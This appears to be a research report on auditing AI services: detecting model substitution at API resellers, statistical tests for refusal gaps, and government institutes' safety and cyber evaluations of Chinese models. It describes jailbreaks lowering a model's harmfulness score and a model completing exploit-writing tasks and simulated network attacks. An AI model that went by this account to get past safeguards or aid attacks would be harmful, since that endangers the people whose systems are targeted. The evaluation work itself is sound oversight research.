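The tester puts the same prompts, typically 20 to 25 of them, to the endpoint and to the reference copy, and collects about ten answers per prompt from each. The test measures how alike two answers are by counting the positions at which they have the same character. It then calculates:

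distance = (average similarity within the reference sample) + (average similarity within the endpoint sample) − 2 × (average similarity between the samples)

Suppose two reference answers match at 30 positions on average, two endpoint answers also match at 30, and a reference answer matches an endpoint answer at 30. The distance is 30 + 30 − 2 × 30 = 0, so there is no sign of a difference. If a reference answer matched an endpoint answer at only 20 positions, the distance would be 30 + 30 − 2 × 20 = 20. To check whether chance could explain that, the tester shuffles all the answers into two random groups and recalculates the distance, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance as large as the real one, the tester concludes that the endpoint differs from the reference.

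In simulations, the test detected compression and watermarking with a median success rate of 77.4%. It caught nearly every swap between different model families, but caught some swaps between Llama models only about three-quarters of the time. Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from Meta's published weights. Some differed as much as a different model would, although that doesn't prove that the host had swapped the model.

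Auditors have since tested gateways that sell closed models. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, did not have GPT-5's weights, so they used OpenAI's official API as the reference. They trained a classifier on its answers to 55 questions and put the same questions to ten gateways five times each. The classifier recognised 97% of the official API's answers as GPT-5. For the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, it recognised between 13% and 97%. One gateway also charged 62.8% more for GPT-4o than its own prices implied.

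The results for unofficial resellers were bad too. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 endpoints from three of these resellers, known as shadow APIs, and 11 (46%) matched a different model from the one advertised. In a trial on endpoints whose models they knew, their fingerprinting method wrongly reported a mismatch for correctly labeled endpoints 3% of the time. At that rate, 24 correctly labeled endpoints would produce about one false alarm, so this error can't explain the 11 mismatches.

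Four of the six DeepSeek endpoints failed the audit. Two advertised as DeepSeek's reasoning model seemed to supply the ordinary chat model, and one chat endpoint looked more like Google's small Gemma 2. On a mathematics competition, one supposed reasoning model scored 39 points below the official one. Price did not predict the loss of accuracy.

The audit also found that Gemini-2.5-flash passed the fingerprint check at all three resellers, but its accuracy on medical questions fell from 84% on Google's API to about 37% through the resellers. Under one kind of jailbreak, its harmfulness score fell from 0.90 to about 0.67. The resellers may have sold the genuine model with its reasoning turned down. A tester who used these resellers would have thought the model safer than it was, even after confirming its identity.

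Resellers can make a swap harder to notice by diverting only some of the traffic. If the real model scores 80% on a test, the substitute scores 40%, and the gateway diverts one query in five, the combined score is 72%, which looks like the score of a slightly weaker model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives a method for estimating the diverted share from the returned text, but the method needs sample answers from the substitute. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (October 2026) adds a low-cost test for gateways (also called relays).

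### Checking a closed model without its weights

A tester can check a gateway against Alibaba's API, as Lin and colleagues did with OpenAI's, but has no equally good way to check Alibaba's API itself, because nobody outside Alibaba has a reference copy of Qwen4-Max. If Alibaba served a compressed model under that name from the first day, outsiders would have no original to compare it with.

A tester can still detect changes in the service by using an earlier sample from the same API as the reference, as Gao and colleagues point out. The tester would collect ten answers to each of 25 prompts on the first day, repeat this regularly, and use the same test to compare each new sample with the first. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed "audit set" of this kind and rerunning it whenever the provider, version or settings change. Zhang and colleagues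 advise mixing in checks daily or every few thousand requests, which is safer because a provider may not announce a change.

The cheapest check uses log probabilities, which measure how likely each possible next word is according to the model. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" and checked the log probabilities for the first piece of the reply. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year, against $146 for Model Equality Testing. The method was also better at detecting small changes. But only 23% of the OpenRouter endpoints they could reach returned log probabilities.

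*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method for detecting changes that needs only the first word of each reply. This kind of monitoring reacts to any change, however small. Fingerprinting is instead meant to identify the model despite small changes, so a service can keep passing fingerprint checks while the developer adjusts it.

Testers can also check the model by trying to reproduce the developer's published scores. This requires a public benchmark and the same settings, which rules out Work360, Alibaba's internal test. Suppose the developer reports 80% and the tester gets 78% on 500 questions. The tester's standard error is about 1.9 points, so the two scores are compatible. A score of 70% would need an explanation, such as a shorter reasoning limit, a different prompt or a different model.

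A substitute model can score about as well as the real one on some benchmarks, so a matching score is weak evidence that a reseller is serving the model it advertises. One reseller's GPT-4o-mini appeared to be Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model. When Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B themselves, it came within two points of the real GPT-4o-mini on a graduate-level science test but was 11 points behind on competition mathematics. Testers should choose benchmarks on which a cheap substitute would do badly.

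### Example: refusal rates of 12% and 18%

Suppose a team sends the same 500 prompts to one named model at an international endpoint and at a mainland endpoint. The international endpoint refuses 60 (12%) and the mainland endpoint refuses 90 (18%). The standard error of the difference is:

√(0.12 × 0.88 / 500 + 0.18 × 0.82 / 500) ≈ 0.0225, or 2.25 percentage points

The 6-point gap is about 2.7 standard errors. If the two endpoints had the same refusal rate, a gap this large would occur less than 1% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.6 to 10.4 points, so the gap is probably real, though it could be small.

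This calculation treats the two sets of prompts as unrelated. Because the team used the same prompts twice, it can get a more sensitive test by counting only the prompts that one endpoint refused and the other answered. If 45 prompts were refused by both endpoints, 15 only by the international one and 45 only by the mainland one, then z = (45 − 15) / √(15 + 45) ≈ 3.9, which is much stronger evidence from the same data. The team should choose this test before seeing the results.

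The team can conclude that the two services treated these prompts differently during the test, but not that they run different models. A stricter mainland filter would produce the same numbers, as would a hidden instruction, an update between the two runs or a busy server whose errors the script counted as refusals. The result also doesn't show which endpoint, if either, runs the model the developer described at launch.

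Some of these explanations are easy to check. The team can alternate between the endpoints so that both are tested at the same time of day, and run the prompts twice on each to see how much its answers vary. It can then sort the 45 prompts that only the mainland endpoint refused by the type of refusal. If 40 of them returned a content-filter error, the filter explains most of the gap. If the model refused in its own words, and those words varied, a different version or a hidden instruction becomes more likely.

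The team also has to say how many comparisons it made. If it compared ten topics and reported only the largest gap, the chance of seeing a gap this large would rise from under 1% to about 7%, even if the services were identical.

The endpoints could still differ even if the measured gap were small. With refusal rates of 12% and 14%, z would be only about 0.9, but the true difference could be as large as 6 points.

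### What to record

Zhang and colleagues found that 187 research papers had used shadow APIs. Readers of such papers can't be sure which model produced the results unless the authors report how they accessed it and checked its identity. Zhang and colleagues recommend publishing the full endpoint address, the claimed version, the dates, the price tier and the results of the identity checks. A report on a test of a closed Chinese service needs a few more details.

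| Item | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Route | Developer's API, cloud, gateway, partner or agreed access, and every company that handled the query |
| Endpoint and region | The full network address and the region the provider gives for it |
| Account type | Personal or institutional, free or paid, country of registration, and any special permission |
| Dates | Start and end of each run, with the time zone |
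| Model identifier | The exact name requested and the exact name returned, including any date in it |
| Filters | Known settings, and separate counts of errors, canned refusals and generated refusals |
| Settings | Hidden instructions, web search, reasoning limit and randomness |
| Checks | The fixed prompts, how often the team repeated them, and what changed |

The team should save every raw reply with its error code, because a later reader may want to classify the refusals differently. If it can't publish all the replies, it can publish the counts and let a trusted reviewer inspect the full set.

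The headline result should also name the service. Readers who see "Qwen4-Max refused 18% of requests" may apply the figure to every version of the model. "Alibaba's Beijing API for Qwen4-Max refused 18% of requests between 1 and 5 December 2026" is clumsier, but another team could check it.

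## How government institutes have tested Chinese models in practice

Government institutes usually self-host the Chinese models they test. They download the published weights and run them on computers they own or rent, so they don't use a Chinese company's service. In July 2026 CAISI and UK AISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 before its weights were published, and their assessment was much narrower than usual. Neither institute appears to have published a test of a model whose weights stay private, such as Qwen4-Max.

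### The usual method

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the clearest account of self-hosting. CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and of DeepSeek's models from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, without querying the developers' APIs or any other company's hosted copy. It used cloud APIs for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, whose weights it could not download.

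Britain's institute, UK AISI, works in a similar way. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and a footnote says the institute did not use the developers' own services. It may have run the models itself or paid an outside host.

CAISI's earlier tests probably relied on self-hosting too. NIST (2025) published the first results, for three DeepSeek models, on 30 September 2025. In December CAISI published results for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and referred readers to the DeepSeek report for its methods. The weights of all four models were public.

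The route is less clear in two later tests. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026), and Japan's AI Safety Institute tested GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) describes the Japanese test in detail.

| Model | Tester and publication date | Weights at the time | Route | What the testers ran |
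|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | CAISI, September 2025 | Public | Probably self-hosted | Capabilities, security, censorship |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | CAISI, December 2025 | Public | Probably self-hosted | Eight benchmarks in four fields; censorship in four languages |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, May 2026 | Public | Self-hosted | Nine benchmarks in five fields |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, July 2026 | Public | Self-hosted | Nine benchmarks in four fields; agent security; safeguards |
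| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | UK AISI, July 2026 | Public | Not the developers' services | 70 short hacking tasks; simulated networks |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Promised | Not stated | One hacking benchmark; one simulated network |
| GLM-5.3 | Japan's institute, October 2026 | Public | Not stated | One hacking benchmark |

Self-hosting a model avoids most of the obstacles to testing it through a service, but American rules can still restrict the work. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, before the DHS order against DeepSeek, and would now need an exception to repeat the test.

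### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the secret tests

CAISI (2026) ran V4 Pro on cloud-based Nvidia H200 and B200 data-centre chips, using DeepSeek's recommended settings. It checked this setup by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions.

Two of the nine benchmarks were not public. One was PortBench, CAISI's own test, in which a model rewrites a software tool in a different programming language. The other was the ARC Prize Foundation's semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. CAISI could run both on V4 Pro without revealing any of the questions to DeepSeek.

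According to DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro performs about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released about two months earlier. CAISI's scores for the two models show where that comparison holds.

| Benchmark | Questions | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (maths) | Public | 97% | 92% | +5 |
| SMT 2025 (maths) | Public | 96% | 94% | +2 |
| FrontierScience | Public | 74% | 72% | +2 |
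| PUMaC 2024 (maths) | Public | 96% | 95% | +1 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 90% | 91% | −1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Public | 74% | 79% | −5 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Public | 32% | 46% | −14 |
| PortBench (software) | Secret | 44% | 60% | −16 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles) | Semi-private | 46% | 63% | −17 |

V4 Pro is slightly ahead on average across the first six rows, but far behind on the two tests that DeepSeek couldn't have seen. CAISI concluded that V4 Pro performs about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

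To get a single figure from nine benchmarks, CAISI used a method from school testing called item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. A model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>δ−θ</sup>)

CAISI estimates each model's capability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the scores. It then puts capability on a scale where 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro got 800 points and Opus 4.6 got 999, so V4 Pro would solve about one in four of the tasks that Opus 4.6 has an even chance of solving.

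The secret tests, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench, strongly affect that result. They are two of the nine benchmarks but make up roughly 30% of V4 Pro's score. This is because CAISI gives each of the five fields equal weight, and ARC-AGI-2 was V4 Pro's only test in abstract reasoning, while PortBench was one of its two tests in software. CAISI says it committed to the set of benchmarks in advance, so it did not pick them because V4 Pro did badly.

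These scores don't prove that DeepSeek trained on the public questions. V4 Pro was also 14 points behind on the hacking benchmark, which is public, although CAISI estimated that score from a subset of the tasks. Both models score above 90% on every maths test, which leaves little room for a gap. The secret tests also measure different skills, and V4 Pro may be worse at long programming jobs and unfamiliar puzzles.

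Whatever the cause, V4 Pro would have looked better to testers limited to public questions. It would have scored within five points of Opus 4.6, or ahead of it, on six of their seven benchmarks. Anyone testing a closed Chinese model is limited in the same way unless they show the developer their secret questions.

CAISI does show its secret questions to some developers. When it runs PortBench on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud APIs, the tasks leave its machines, though the hidden scoring checks can stay on them. DeepSeek could complain about unequal treatment, as it could with FrontierMath. I expect the American companies' contracts with CAISI to restrict what they do with the tasks, but outsiders can't verify this.

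### What self-hosting doesn't measure

Testing a self-hosted model does not cover the product built around it. CAISI warns that tests of the developers' APIs might give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

In its safeguards test of GLM-5.2, CAISI gave the model 30 plainly malicious requests about hacking, first as written and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them either way. It then worked through ten exploit-writing tasks that had no openly malicious framing and refused none of them. A provider's abuse team might well have closed the account partway through this work.

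CAISI ran GLM-5.2 without any added filters, because someone who downloads the weights would have none. It tested the American models with their filters on, as the public gets them. This is a fair way to find out what a criminal can get from each model, but it doesn't fairly compare Z.ai's service with OpenAI's, because Z.ai's API has its own filters.

The same problem affects tests of censorship. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party talking points in CAISI's test when questioned in Chinese, and 7% in English. If CAISI ran the weights itself, those figures exclude the blocking that users encounter on Moonshot's own chatbot. The chatbot might even have scored better on this measure while telling users less, because an answer that a filter deletes can't repeat a talking point.

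CAISI also had to guess which version of GLM-5.2 to run. Z.ai published the model at full precision and in a compressed form called FP8, which stores each weight in one byte instead of two. CAISI chose FP8 because a listing on the gateway OpenRouter suggested that Z.ai serves that version to its customers. It then reproduced Z.ai's scores on two public benchmarks to check that compression had not seriously reduced the model's performance.

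UK AISI didn't use the developers' services, so it estimated costs from their advertised prices. It put one long attempt at a simulated network attack at about $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

### Kimi K3: testing before the weights arrived

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment on 23 July, a week after launch and before the weights were due. This was faster than for GLM-5.2, whose assessment CAISI finished 22 days after the model's release and NIST (2026) published nine days later.

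The assessment was also limited. The institutes said they ran only a selective set of cyber evaluations because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", and they published detailed results for two tests, both about hacking. Testing of GLM-5.2 had also covered software, science and maths benchmarks, attempts to hijack it as an agent, and sensitive biology questions.

The first test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web code. It measures how far a model gets towards a working attack on each flaw. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which the leading models reached on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

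In the second test, the model had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps, and the best American models averaged 28.5.

One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Kimi K3's overall cyber score also has a wider margin of error than other models' scores, because the institutes estimated it from ExploitBench alone. Even this margin can't fully account for the skills that ExploitBench doesn't test. The finding that Kimi K3 was well behind the leading models looks reliable, since both tests showed large gaps, but its exact position among the weaker models is much less certain.

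The institutes don't say in their assessment how they accessed Kimi K3. Before the weights were public, they presumably needed Moonshot's service, a host Moonshot had supplied, or an early copy. A few days earlier, UK AISI had written that it would test Kimi K3 "on this same basis" as GLM-5.2 once the weights were public, which suggests that the first test used a different route. Moonshot's own API seems the most likely route, but there is little evidence for this.

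The main problem may have been that the institutes were holding back secret tests or had access for only a few days. A shortage of capacity doesn't look like the main one, because ten attempts at the network attack, at up to 100 million tokens each, could use a billion tokens.

The institutes reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, but it is unclear whether they used Moonshot's API or a private copy of the model. If they used the API, Moonshot's filters did not block the work either, and any customer might have got the same help. If they used a private copy, the finding doesn't show whether the filters would have blocked it.

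Government institutes don't seem to have since published fuller tests of Kimi K3. They updated their page on 12 August, more than two weeks after the weights were due, but it still has the same selective results. In late November, UK AISI's blog index listed nothing newer on the model. UK AISI may have run fuller tests without publishing them, as it did with several open models in 2025.

*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes how Irregular, a private security firm, ran its own copy of the model's weights through three sets of tests. Kimi K3 became the first open-weight model to solve a challenge in CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attack scenarios on which every publicly evaluated model had scored zero at the end of 2025.

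Kimi K3 had no confirmed successes on FrontierCyber, Irregular's hardest test set, in which models look for weaknesses in real software. Running such a test through a Chinese API would be reckless, because if the model found a serious flaw, the model's developer would have the details in its logs before the software's maker knew about it.

The closed period before a lab releases a model's weights is becoming a regular problem for governments that want an early warning, because they can test only the service until then. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August to test and strengthen its safety controls, after warning that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.ai had a good reason to wait, but the delay was not a one-off, as Moonshot held back Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights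 for 12 days in October.

### When the setup is at fault

Japan's test of GLM-5.3 shows that a result can be badly wrong even when no one has tampered with the model. On ExploitBench, which the institute scored out of 16, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61, while its predecessor, GLM-5.2, averaged 2.80. This was odd because others had reported that the new model was better at hacking.

The logs showed why GLM-5.3 had scored low. On 32 of the 41 tasks, it had never called the tool that grades its work, so it got no credit for anything it might have written. Only 6.4% of the exchanges contained a record of the model's reasoning. The institute changed three settings, which controlled whether the software explicitly turned on reasoning mode, kept the reasoning it received, and sent earlier reasoning back to the model with each new message. GLM-5.3's average then rose to 8.34, while GLM-5.2's rose only to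 3.37 under the new settings.

The institute changed all three settings at once, so it can't tell which one mattered. It's also unclear whether the institute ran the weights or used an API, and the same mistake is possible with either.

CAISI routinely reproduces a developer's score to catch this kind of error, but a check on GPQA-Diamond would probably have missed this one. The benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions, so a model can do well on it even if the software discards its reasoning between messages. CAISI avoided the problem by following the developers' advice to preserve the reasoning. Reproducing a score on a long agent task is a better check. Z.ai reported about 8.70 for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, so a tester who got 0.61 would have known that something was wrong.

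That check depends on the developer publishing a suitable score. Z.ai published no cyber results for GLM-5.2, and the Kimi K3 assessment doesn't mention reproducing any of Moonshot's scores. A closed service that hid the model's reasoning could make the check even harder, since the tester would have no reasoning to send back.

Comparing scores from different institutes also requires caution. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report, 24% in the joint assessment two weeks later, and 17.5% and then 21% in Japan. For GLM-5.3, 日本時事新聞 gives CAISI's score as about 9.8 out of 16. However, CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task, while Japan's institute made only one attempt.

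### Who has tested the fully closed models

Every model in the first table had weights that were public or promised, unlike Qwen4-Max and Doubao Seed 2.1. NIST's news list in early December included an item on GLM-5.3 but nothing on Qwen4-Max or Doubao, and AISI's blog index in late November mentioned neither of those two.

This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. NIST's list also omits the Kimi K2 Thinking evaluation, and Qwen4-Max had been on general sale for less than three weeks. The absence of Seed 2.1 is stronger evidence, since ByteDance launched it in June. CAISI's job still includes testing adversaries' models under its new name, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The page describes the center's capability evaluations as unclassified, so intelligence agencies may be doing other work that will not be made public.

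Taiwan's National Security Bureau has tested at least one closed service, Doubao, which was among the five Chinese apps it inspected in 2025. The bureau doesn't appear to have published benchmark scores that could be compared with CAISI's.

China's own institutes have tested more models, but they publish less about each one. CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, evaluated two DeepSeek models, nine of Alibaba's Qwen models and four of Zhipu's GLM models in July 2025. It rated nine of the 15 as medium risk, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* in ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. CAICT anonymised most of the results, so a foreign buyer often can't tell which company's model had which problem.

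Commercial rankings, such as Arena's, do name the models. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, has tested earlier Qwen Max models through their APIs. These rankings help a business decide which model writes better code, but they don't show whether a model would help someone attack a power company.

Academic teams come closest to testing safeguards. The studies of Chinese chat services and of questions about Taiwan's sovereignty both included closed models but were mainly about political censorship. Spörer asked Qwen3 Max about company finances. These studies don't replace testing the current model for dangerous abilities.

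CAISI or UK AISI could run the same two tests on Qwen4-Max that were used on Kimi K3. At QwenCloud's prices, ten attempts at the simulated network attack would cost between $1,500 and $4,500 in total if each attempt used its full 100 million tokens. Alibaba would have to let an account spend days trying to break into simulated computers.

A low score would also be ambiguous. Kimi K3 attempted the attacks, so its failures probably reflected its ability. If Qwen4-Max stopped at step 5, the testers would have to work out whether it was incapable, trained to hold back or cut off by a filter. For its capability tests of American models, CAISI used versions with the filters switched off, which aren't available to the public and were presumably supplied by the developers. Alibaba's contract refers to customers asking for a different filter threshold, but it would be awkward for Alibaba to agree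 to this for a foreign government that wants to measure hacking ability.
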